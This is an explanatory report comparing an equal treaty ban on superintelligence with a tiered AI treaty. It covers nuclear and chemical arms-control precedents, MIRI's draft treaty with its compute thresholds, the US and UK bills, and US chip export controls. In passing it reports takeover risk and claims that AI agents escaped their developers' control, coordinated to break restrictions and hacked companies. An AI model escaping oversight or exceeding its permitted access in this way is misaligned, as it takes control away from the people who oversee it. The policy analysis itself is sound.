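# An equal ban on superintelligence or a tiered AI treaty

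## What is the difference between an equal ban and a tiered treaty?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but many leading AI companies have made building one their stated goal, and a number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want states to forbid or restrict the attempt by treaty. Such a treaty could take two basic forms. An equal ban would put every party under the same central prohibition, so that no state could build superintelligence or let a company build it. A tiered treaty would permit some parties what it forbids to others. In the version people usually have in mind, the few leading AI states would continue developing frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) while the rest abstained. The leading AI states are those whose developers build frontier AI, at present the United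 States and China.

States could also create an international monopoly, in which only one international body may develop the most advanced AI, or they could apply the tiers to companies, licensing some but not others.

People who want a treaty of any kind start from the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public petition for a prohibition, lists concerns including human economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and extinction. A former UK Defence Secretary, who for years thought nuclear war the gravest threat to humanity, argues for a prohibition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The technical worry is that people might not be able to control such a system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,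 explain that an automated training process sets an AI model's hundreds of billions of numerical weights, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can say with confidence what goals the resulting model will pursue in a new situation. If it were also far more capable than people, it might permanently take power from them. Experts disagree about how likely this is; many put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. National laws would not be enough, because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months.

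### Three treaties to copy from

Negotiators could use existing arms control treaties as models for either design, and nuclear weapons are covered by treaties of both kinds.

The model for a tiered treaty is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which divides its parties into two classes by a cutoff date. The text, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet the test: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. No other state can qualify later under this definition. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons or after an amendment that all five would have to approve.

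The treaty places different obligations on the two classes. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state acquire its own. It does not require them to give up the weapons they have. Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article IV, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology must cooperate in spreading its benefits. Article VI commits every party, but mainly the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Carl Robichaud, who writes on nuclear history in the magazine Asterisk, notes that this duty has no timeline. The non-nuclear states gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons immediately, in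 a way that inspectors can check. In return, they got help with civilian energy and a promise to negotiate. States have argued over the fairness of that exchange ever since.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, applies the same ban to every party, with no cut-off date and no second class of party. Article I, which the US government reproduces on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, binds each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to prepare militarily for their use, or to help anyone else do these things. Some parties already had chemical weapons when they joined, and the convention gives them extra duties as possessor states, meaning states that already have the weapon or technology a treaty restricts. Article IV, on the site of the OPCW, the organisation in The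 Hague that administers the convention, requires a possessor state to open its weapons to inspectors as soon as it has declared them. After that, the state may move the weapons only to a destruction plant, must open the plant to inspectors and their monitoring instruments, and must destroy all the weapons.

The third model applies the chemical approach to nuclear weapons. A United Nations conference adopted the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (TPNW) on 7 July 2017. Its first article opens with the same "never under any circumstances" and bans a longer list of acts, including threatening to use nuclear weapons and letting another state station them on one's territory. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* reports that supporters say the treaty closes a "legal gap", since the NPT nowhere expressly outlaws the weapons themselves.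 None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or ratified the TPNW, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

The drafters nevertheless gave those nine two ways to join. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its arsenal first, then join and cooperate with an international authority that verifies the destruction. Or it can join first, take its weapons off operational status immediately, and submit a plan within 60 days for eliminating its whole programme. The treaty left the deadline for completing that plan to the first meeting of the parties, which chose ten years in Vienna in 2022. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* adds that the other parties may grant up to five more years, and that ten might be enough even for the American and Russian stockpiles. States that host another country's weapons have only 90 days to have them removed,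 according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

### Five scales

"Equal" and "tiered" describe only the central rule of a treaty. Every treaty also has to settle who decides, whom inspectors visit, how long each party has to comply, and who acts against a violator. A treaty can treat states unequally in any of these respects, and the inequality can favor either side.

| | NPT | CWC | TPNW |
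|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Five states may keep nuclear weapons; no other party may acquire them | No party may have chemical weapons | No party may have nuclear weapons |
| Who votes or vetoes | Each of the five can block an amendment, as can each member of the IAEA's board | Any party can block an amendment to the main articles; an elected council of 41 supervises | Two thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment; nobody has a veto |
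| Who is inspected | Only non-nuclear states have to accept inspection | All parties, possessor states most heavily | All parties, with stricter terms for states that had weapons after 7 July 2017 |
| Time to comply | Non-nuclear states at once; no disarmament deadline for the five | Possessor states had ten years from 1997, extendable by five | Nuclear-armed states that join get ten years, extendable by up to five; host states get 90 days |
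| Who enforces | In practice the UN Security Council, where the five hold vetoes | The parties' conference can suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the UN | Nobody has power to impose penalties; the parties' meeting can help to settle disputes |

The NPT's voting rules are less unequal than its reputation suggests. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party that is then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A non-nuclear state therefore also has a veto while it sits on the board. In 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to continue the treaty, its text required only a simple majority with no special votes, and they extended it indefinitely. The CWC gives stronger states a slight advantage, because each region elects its members of the executive council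 but as a rule reserves some of its seats for the states with the largest chemical industries.

The two nuclear treaties differ most in verification, the ways in which parties check that the others comply. Article III of the NPT requires each non-nuclear party to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its peaceful nuclear material, but it doesn't require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. Under the TPNW, a party that has not owned nuclear weapons since 7 July 2017 must have the standard safeguards agreement and keep any obligations it already had. A party that owned them at any time after that date must also accept terms that give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere on its territory. The TPNW therefore has a cut-off date, as the NPT does, but it places the stricter requirements on states that had the weapons after that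 date. South Africa, which by Robichaud's account dismantled its six warheads in 1989, has to meet only the standard requirements.

A disarmament deadline can amount to a temporary tier. The TPNW's disarmament clause begins "Notwithstanding Article 1 (a)", which lets a nuclear-armed state that joins keep its weapons lawfully for a decade, while no other party may own any. The CWC gave its possessor states the same kind of grace period. Without one, neither treaty could have let possessors join before they disarmed. The NPT sets no deadline for its five nuclear-weapon states to disarm, so its tier has no end date.

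Superintelligence is an unusual case because nobody has it. If a ban covered only superintelligence, there would be no stocks to destroy and no need for a grace period. If the ban also covered frontier AI to leave a safety margin, the United States and China would be possessor states, with models and data centres that other parties lack. The treaty would then have to specify what they must do about those models and data centres, and by when.

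Formally equal treaties rely on unequal institutions most often for enforcement. The NPT has no penalty clause, and punishment for suspected proliferators has come largely through the UN Security Council, which authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and all five are now strengthening their arsenals, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, observed in 2026. The CWC bans chemical weapons for these five states as it does for everyone else, but its most serious cases can still go to the same council. The TPNW avoids the council by having no sanctions. A party can leave by notifying the UN Secretary-General and waiting a year, or longer if it is at war when the year ends.

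How much this matters depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after it stops complying. If breakout takes years, even slow enforcers can respond. If it takes weeks, parties have to rely on deterrence or on a weapons taboo, a shared sense that using or owning a weapon is unthinkable, whatever its military value. For AI, breakout time depends largely on hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too short under a treaty that leaves existing AI chips in place; if states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

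Some inequality never appears in a treaty's text. Fehl (2013), in *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, traced arms control institutions from 1945 onwards and found that one form of inequality kept replacing or supplementing another, with no steady trend towards deeper inequality. She counts exclusivity and informality as forms of inequality, along with hierarchy, which she defines as any recognised difference in rights among a group's members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is both exclusive and informal to some degree. After India's 1974 nuclear test, a handful of exporting states began to meet and set voluntary guidelines for what they would sell to everyone else, without a vote of the NPT's members. Fehl also discusses the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners celebrated as a victory over great-power dominance because states concluded it against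 the objections of the United States and other major powers. They did so by keeping potential spoilers out of the talks, which made the process less egalitarian than the one it replaced.

### One rule, two managers

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues attach to their paper shows how much a treaty's position can differ from one scale to another. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft is an equal ban by the definition used here, because Article I forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means".

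Nobody can tell in advance exactly how capable a new model will be, so the draft puts that prohibition into practice with a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train one AI model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend such thresholds as a measurable proxy for risk, but warn that any fixed number goes out of date as better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones do not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the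 upper one in roughly two years.

These limits apply equally to laboratories in California and Nairobi. All parties also have the same 120 days to move their larger clusters of AI chips into declared sites open to inspection, which is a much bigger job for a country with many data centres than for one with few.

The treaty is run far less equally. An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body that administers the limits. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one party can demand when it suspects another. Read alone, the article on these inspections would seem to let either country stop an inspection of itself. Under the CWC, by contrast, the council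 can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote, in which the inspected state takes no part.

The approval process for medium-sized training runs is even more lopsided. Each run needs written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the facility. This is reciprocal for those two countries, since each has an inspector in the other's data centres, but one-sided for every other country. A French company would need both signatures to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, but an American or Chinese company would never need a French signature.

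Scher and colleagues argue that the structure reflects geopolitical realities and keeps the agreement quick to amend. Their proposal leaves room for more states on the council and has council members pay the regular budget. But the states that control decisions can also control what the treaty permits. The technical body may authorise training runs above the 10^24 limit for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects. Its head can also change the limit in an emergency, but after thirty days the new limit stands only if both countries agree to it.

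## What do the calls for a ban on superintelligence ask for?

Few supporters of a ban have written anything as detailed as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The best-known demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is one sentence long. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, launched it on 22 October 2025, and more than 15,000 people had signed it by that evening. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and also "strong public buy-in".

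The organisers wanted to show how widely people oppose a race to superintelligence, and they gathered an unusual mix of signatories. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, now dated 27 March 2026), lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's petition page counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The protest group PauseAI gives a figure above 110,000 in *Don't let AI companies gamble with our future*, which may be a later count.

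The institute released an American opinion poll at the same time. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this to mean that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the last figure, since people can dislike the lack of regulation, or have no opinion about it, without opposing superintelligence. The 64% is better evidence of support for the Statement, though the poll covered only one country and the campaign itself published it.

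### What one sentence leaves open

The signatories disagree on whether they signed a ban. In the same press release, Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and calls it a demand for adequate safety measures, while Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. The organisers also define superintelligence in two ways. On the petition page, it must significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while in the press release it only has to outperform them at most tasks, a level that developers would reach sooner.

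The text also does not specify which states the prohibition would bind. Taken literally, it rules out a treaty that lets the United States or China build superintelligence before the conditions are met. It is compatible with a tiered treaty that lets those two countries continue developing frontier AI but bars everyone from building superintelligence, and with a national ban in a single country. It does not make anyone responsible for verification.

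Somebody also has to decide when developers have met the conditions. "Broad" consensus could mean a bare majority of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and signatories may differ about how much risk counts as safe. The blogger thezvi, who signed, would wait until the risk of everyone dying is very low, though not zero (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). Public buy-in is even harder to judge, because the sentence does not specify whose buy-in is needed. If each country judged its own public, one government could declare that its citizens had agreed and start building while another was still consulting. The equal ban would then have become a tiered one, even though nobody had amended it.

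According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement lacked detail on how a moratorium would work and that one would be difficult to carry out. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details. The vagueness probably helped Rice and Bannon to sign the same text, but it also means that negotiators can learn very little from their signatures about which treaty either of them would accept.

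### From a petition to legislation

In June, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, set out a more definite plan in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). The United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere else. It would then join other countries in an agreement under which each member stops development on its own territory, and members would "trust but verify". If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The same rule would apply to every member, and in practice members would also press it on states that had never accepted it.

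In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. Miotti thinks members of a ban could check one another because so few firms can supply the hardware. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Large data centres are also hard to hide; the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images. But the article doesn't propose a threshold, an inspectorate or a voting rule. Its historical parallel is nuclear non-proliferation, which rests on a tiered treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Miotti points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict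 since 1945, but the first 23 years of that record came before the NPT.

By then two legislatures had bills to consider. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced theirs on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban would be permanent, unlike the Statement's, which has conditions for lifting it. A separate pause on advanced AI would end once a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors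 call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence much more broadly than the Statement does. The definition in their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", any that developers could easily modify to do so, and any able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that matches people is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Axios reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*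 (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection is serious. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, but the sponsors justify it partly by citing existing systems that escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. The definition matters even more for a treaty. If negotiators adopted Sanders and Casar's wording instead of the Statement's, the United States and China might both enter the treaty as possessor states. The new department would also have to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", much as chemical weapons inspectors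 do with stockpiles.

Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, supported by allied coordination and export controls, but it doesn't specify what form those agreements should take. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev in an interview for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Those negotiations led to a deal that bound only the two nuclear powers that made it. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

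The British bill has a narrower definition and stricter penalties. ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it on 8 September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that surpassed every living mathematician would not count unless it could also threaten the state in this way.

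Testing for such a capability directly would be reckless, so the bill targets its precursors. Ministers would monitor supplies of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: attack computer networks, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology such as weapons. The bill would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial share of the work of improving AI. An individual convicted of developing superintelligence, even through recklessness, could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The prohibition would also apply to the Crown, so the British government could not develop superintelligence either.

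*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm news service Out-Law, notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government does not support this one, although Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A member of the House of Lords asked which international talks on superintelligence the government was holding. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described shared research on AI risks and a network of countries that measure AI systems, but did not mention a ban.

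### Could middle powers go first?

ControlAI wants national prohibitions to be a first step toward an international agreement, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two houses of parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing". This comes close to a plan for middle powers, states with some influence but far less AI capacity than the leading countries, to start a ban themselves.

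Such a coalition would have some leverage if it included the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The landmine treaty of 1997 is a precedent, and it protected people even without the major powers because landmines do their damage where armies lay them. But a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave out the two states most likely to build it. Scher and colleagues would begin with those two because they expect most other countries to follow. They also warn that an agreement between the two alone would not last, since without enforcement in the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

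Parliamentary support for a ban is also weaker than the headline numbers suggest. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of extinction from superintelligence. Most appear to be British, since Sobel says the coalition he joined has more than 125 parliamentarians. They call for binding limits on the most powerful AI, and some would extend those limits to a ban. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, asks for even less, a global slowdown through international agreements. Someone could support binding limits or a slowdown and still reject both a permanent ban and an equal treaty.

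| Proposal | What it would ban | Whom it would bind | Who would check | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | After scientific consensus and public buy-in; nobody named to judge |
| Treaty proposed by Miotti | Developing superintelligence | Members, with pressure on outsiders | Members, by means not specified | Not specified |
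| US bill, Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | People and companies under US law | A new federal department | Never; only the pause on advanced AI is temporary |
| UK bill, ControlAI | AI that could overcome the British state's forces and government | People, companies and the Crown | British ministers | No condition in the prohibition |
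| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, and any training run above 10^24 FLOP | All parties | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

### The fullest version

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 supplies most of the missing details. It uses training compute thresholds where the two bills rely on precursors, and the thresholds are deliberately low. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was already public in 2025, took about five times the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling, by 2025. The draft would therefore stop new frontier models as well as superintelligence.

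The proposed ban would let companies keep running existing models under supervision, so no party would have a stockpile to destroy. At least at first, the leading AI states would therefore have more capable models than other states could lawfully train.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. No one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. MIRI compares that amount to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors would have about two years to find a hidden cluster of that size before a training run on it reached the ceiling, but only about a week before the run passed the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Enforcing the lower threshold outside monitored facilities would therefore depend mostly on honest reporting and good intelligence.

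MIRI's May 2026 account keeps all three figures. It also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first, broad training. Without this separate limit, a developer barred from training a large new model could use the whole compute allowance to improve an existing one.

Scher and colleagues think a treaty must do more than count chips and operations, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^24 does today, yet it would need only simple approval under the treaty. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be able to train dangerous models. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across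 many sites, and on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or cut the computation they need. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal. To check compliance, the parties would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This seems feasible to Scher and colleagues because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that AI able to do much of this research would undermine an agreement focused on training, and that governments would then also have to control how people use existing models.

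On the five scales, the draft is equal in its central rule and its deadlines. It is least equal in how decisions are made, and MIRI acknowledges that the Executive Council may never grow beyond the United States and China. Inspection covers every party, but the same two countries supply the inspectors who approve training runs, and both also commit to independent checks with their own intelligence services. Enforcement is formally open to all parties. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may impose sanctions and, in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, carry out a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. Few states could carry out such an attack, and the council would review whether it was necessary and proportionate.

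MIRI traces the draft's first article to Article I of the NPT, which binds only the five nuclear-weapon states. Scher and colleagues extend it to all parties and drop the exemption that let the five keep their nuclear weapons. A party does not have to enforce the ban on outsiders itself, but it must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others that do.

The draft is also more specific than the Statement about how a ban might end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until a research field has a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and there is an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They also suggest requiring controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution, so their equal ban could give way to something like an international monopoly. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Their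 conditions do not include public consent, which is one of the Statement's two requirements. Any fundamental change needs an amendment on which the whole council agrees, so the United States or China could keep the ban in force even after scientists everywhere had declared superintelligence safe.

### Is a ban premature?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, told the Financial Times in 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could match even a cat at learning. He also considered regulating AI research counterproductive. If he is right, a ban would have real drawbacks and prevent nothing for a long time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

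They answer that waiting is the riskier mistake, because no one can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. By the time a government has proof of the danger, the dangerous model may already exist. Each year of delay also puts more chips in more places, perhaps including secret state facilities, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Miotti adds that within a few years, superintelligence may require so little hardware that nobody can monitor it.

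LeCun's objection is now much weaker as a claim about timing. Three years after he made it, OpenAI's president was suggesting that the company's newest model might count as AGI. According to Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. The objection is stronger as a point about drafting. The proposals variously define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people at most tasks, equals them, or has power over the British state, and these differences suggest that lawmakers do not yet know exactly what they are prohibiting.

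LeCun also expects human-level AI to come from a different kind of system than today's language models. Scher and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and accept that other approaches would probably need far less computation and that their agreement would not hold if one of these approaches succeeded. The research restrictions could be widened to cover such work, but inspectors would then have to identify dangerous research without being able to look for large data centres.

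## What would a tiered AI treaty look like, and why would leading AI states prefer it?

An equal ban would require the United States and China to give up more than any other country, since their companies are the closest to building superintelligence. A tiered treaty would let them keep most of what they would lose under a ban. No government appears to have published a draft of such a treaty. The idea exists in academic models, strategy papers and interviews, and the United States has built a working version on its own through export controls.

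### Who would be in the club?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the model closest to the NPT, called NPT+. Under NPT+, a small club of major powers would keep the technology, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for their own use of it. The members would also compensate excluded states with economic help and access to the club's models.

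Compensation of this kind is easier with AI than with most weapons. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and people can use one over the internet without having a copy. A country with no right to train frontier AI could still use it in hospitals and offices, though it would depend on the club, which could cut off its access.

Emery-Xu and colleagues don't specify how a state would qualify, and they offer no counterpart to the NPT's cut-off date. They suggest a ledger of advanced chips, or location trackers on the chips, to limit how much computing power builds up outside the major powers. This would in effect divide the tiers by amount of hardware. They also don't recommend NPT+ over its competitors, and think it is too soon to tell whether a non-proliferation regime, verified limits on everyone or an international monopoly is most feasible.

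A second design, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), draws the line much lower. It aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify that owners had scrapped obsolete ones.

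Most states fall on neither side of this line. Brazil is not a pariah, so it could buy chips, and the licensing scheme alone would not stop it from building frontier AI. The strategy relies on the threat of sabotage by rivals to deter the major powers from any project aimed at dominance. China's position is unclear. The strategy needs China and other superpowers to help against rogue actors, yet the paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes licensed chips "illegally to China".

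In 2026 the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, proposed a deal that would start with the United States and China. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that both governments should review AI models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Companies would also stop publishing the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. He thinks every other country would have to sign up because none has an independent "tech stack", the chain of technology from chips to models. He worries most about criminals and terrorists. The same rule would formally apply to every country, so a French company could release any model that passed the review. The deal would still be unequal, because the United States and China would write the rule and could later hold other countries to stricter terms by withholding chips.

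Officials have taken small steps in this direction, though none restricts what other states may build. In May 2026 the US and Chinese governments discussed a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries the "AI superpowers", Semafor reported. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

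Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, seems to want different tiers even among the leading AI states. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as seeking agreements that put "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

How a treaty decides which states belong in the upper tier matters as much as which states end up there. A cut-off date would permanently exclude any state that missed it, and if negotiators announced the date in advance, states near the frontier would have a reason to rush. A training compute threshold would admit any state that could buy enough chips, which would reward the build-up the treaty is supposed to prevent. A named list would avoid both problems, but each name would be a political decision that excluded states could dispute. Certification would let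 states join later, once outsiders had checked their safety and security, but none of the designs above uses it for states.

### Tiers without a treaty

The United States can sort countries into tiers without their agreement and without giving the excluded ones anything in return. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them and American expertise. Emery-Xu and colleagues class these restrictions as unilateral non-proliferation. The restrictions work outside the United States because companies along the supply chain depend on American chip design software and would lose access to it if they broke the rules.

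In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that sorted all countries into three groups with different access to AI chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Washington has begun to control AI models as well as chips. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes the controls it had set up by July 2026 as a de facto licensing regime for American models.

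The chip controls put China in the lower tier, whereas the NPT included the Soviet Union, America's main rival, among its five privileged states. Any treaty that put China in the upper tier would therefore have to reverse part of current American practice. Mallaby would keep the controls for now but consider loosening them in exchange for China's agreement, because he estimates that they have left China only about six months behind. McGuire replies that the shortage of chips will hurt China more as frontier AI needs more computing power, so Washington would be trading away a growing advantage.

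Beijing may also value the offer less than Washington expects. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Beijing's objections had kept Nvidia from selling them any by mid-May 2026.

Allies can undermine export controls too. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, while Soviet submarines were getting much quieter propellers. After the Cold War, governments replaced CoCom with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

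| Design | Who may build frontier AI | Where the line falls | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | A club of major powers | Not specified; chip tracking would limit computing power elsewhere | Economic help and use of the club's models |
| Licensing against rogue actors | Any state that is not a pariah, subject to deterrence | A licence for each sale of advanced chips | Chips, if the buyer qualifies |
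| US-China deal | Anyone who accepts the two countries' safety rules | Whether a country can do without their technology | A share in the protection, but no say in the rules |
| US export controls | Anyone who can get American chips or do without them | Country and type of chip | Nothing guaranteed |

### What the leaders gain

The most obvious attraction of tiers is that they protect a lead. Bessent said in May that keeping America's lead over China in AI was "of utmost importance". An equal ban would end the contest while the United States is ahead, but a tiered treaty would shut out new competitors and leave the leader free to continue.

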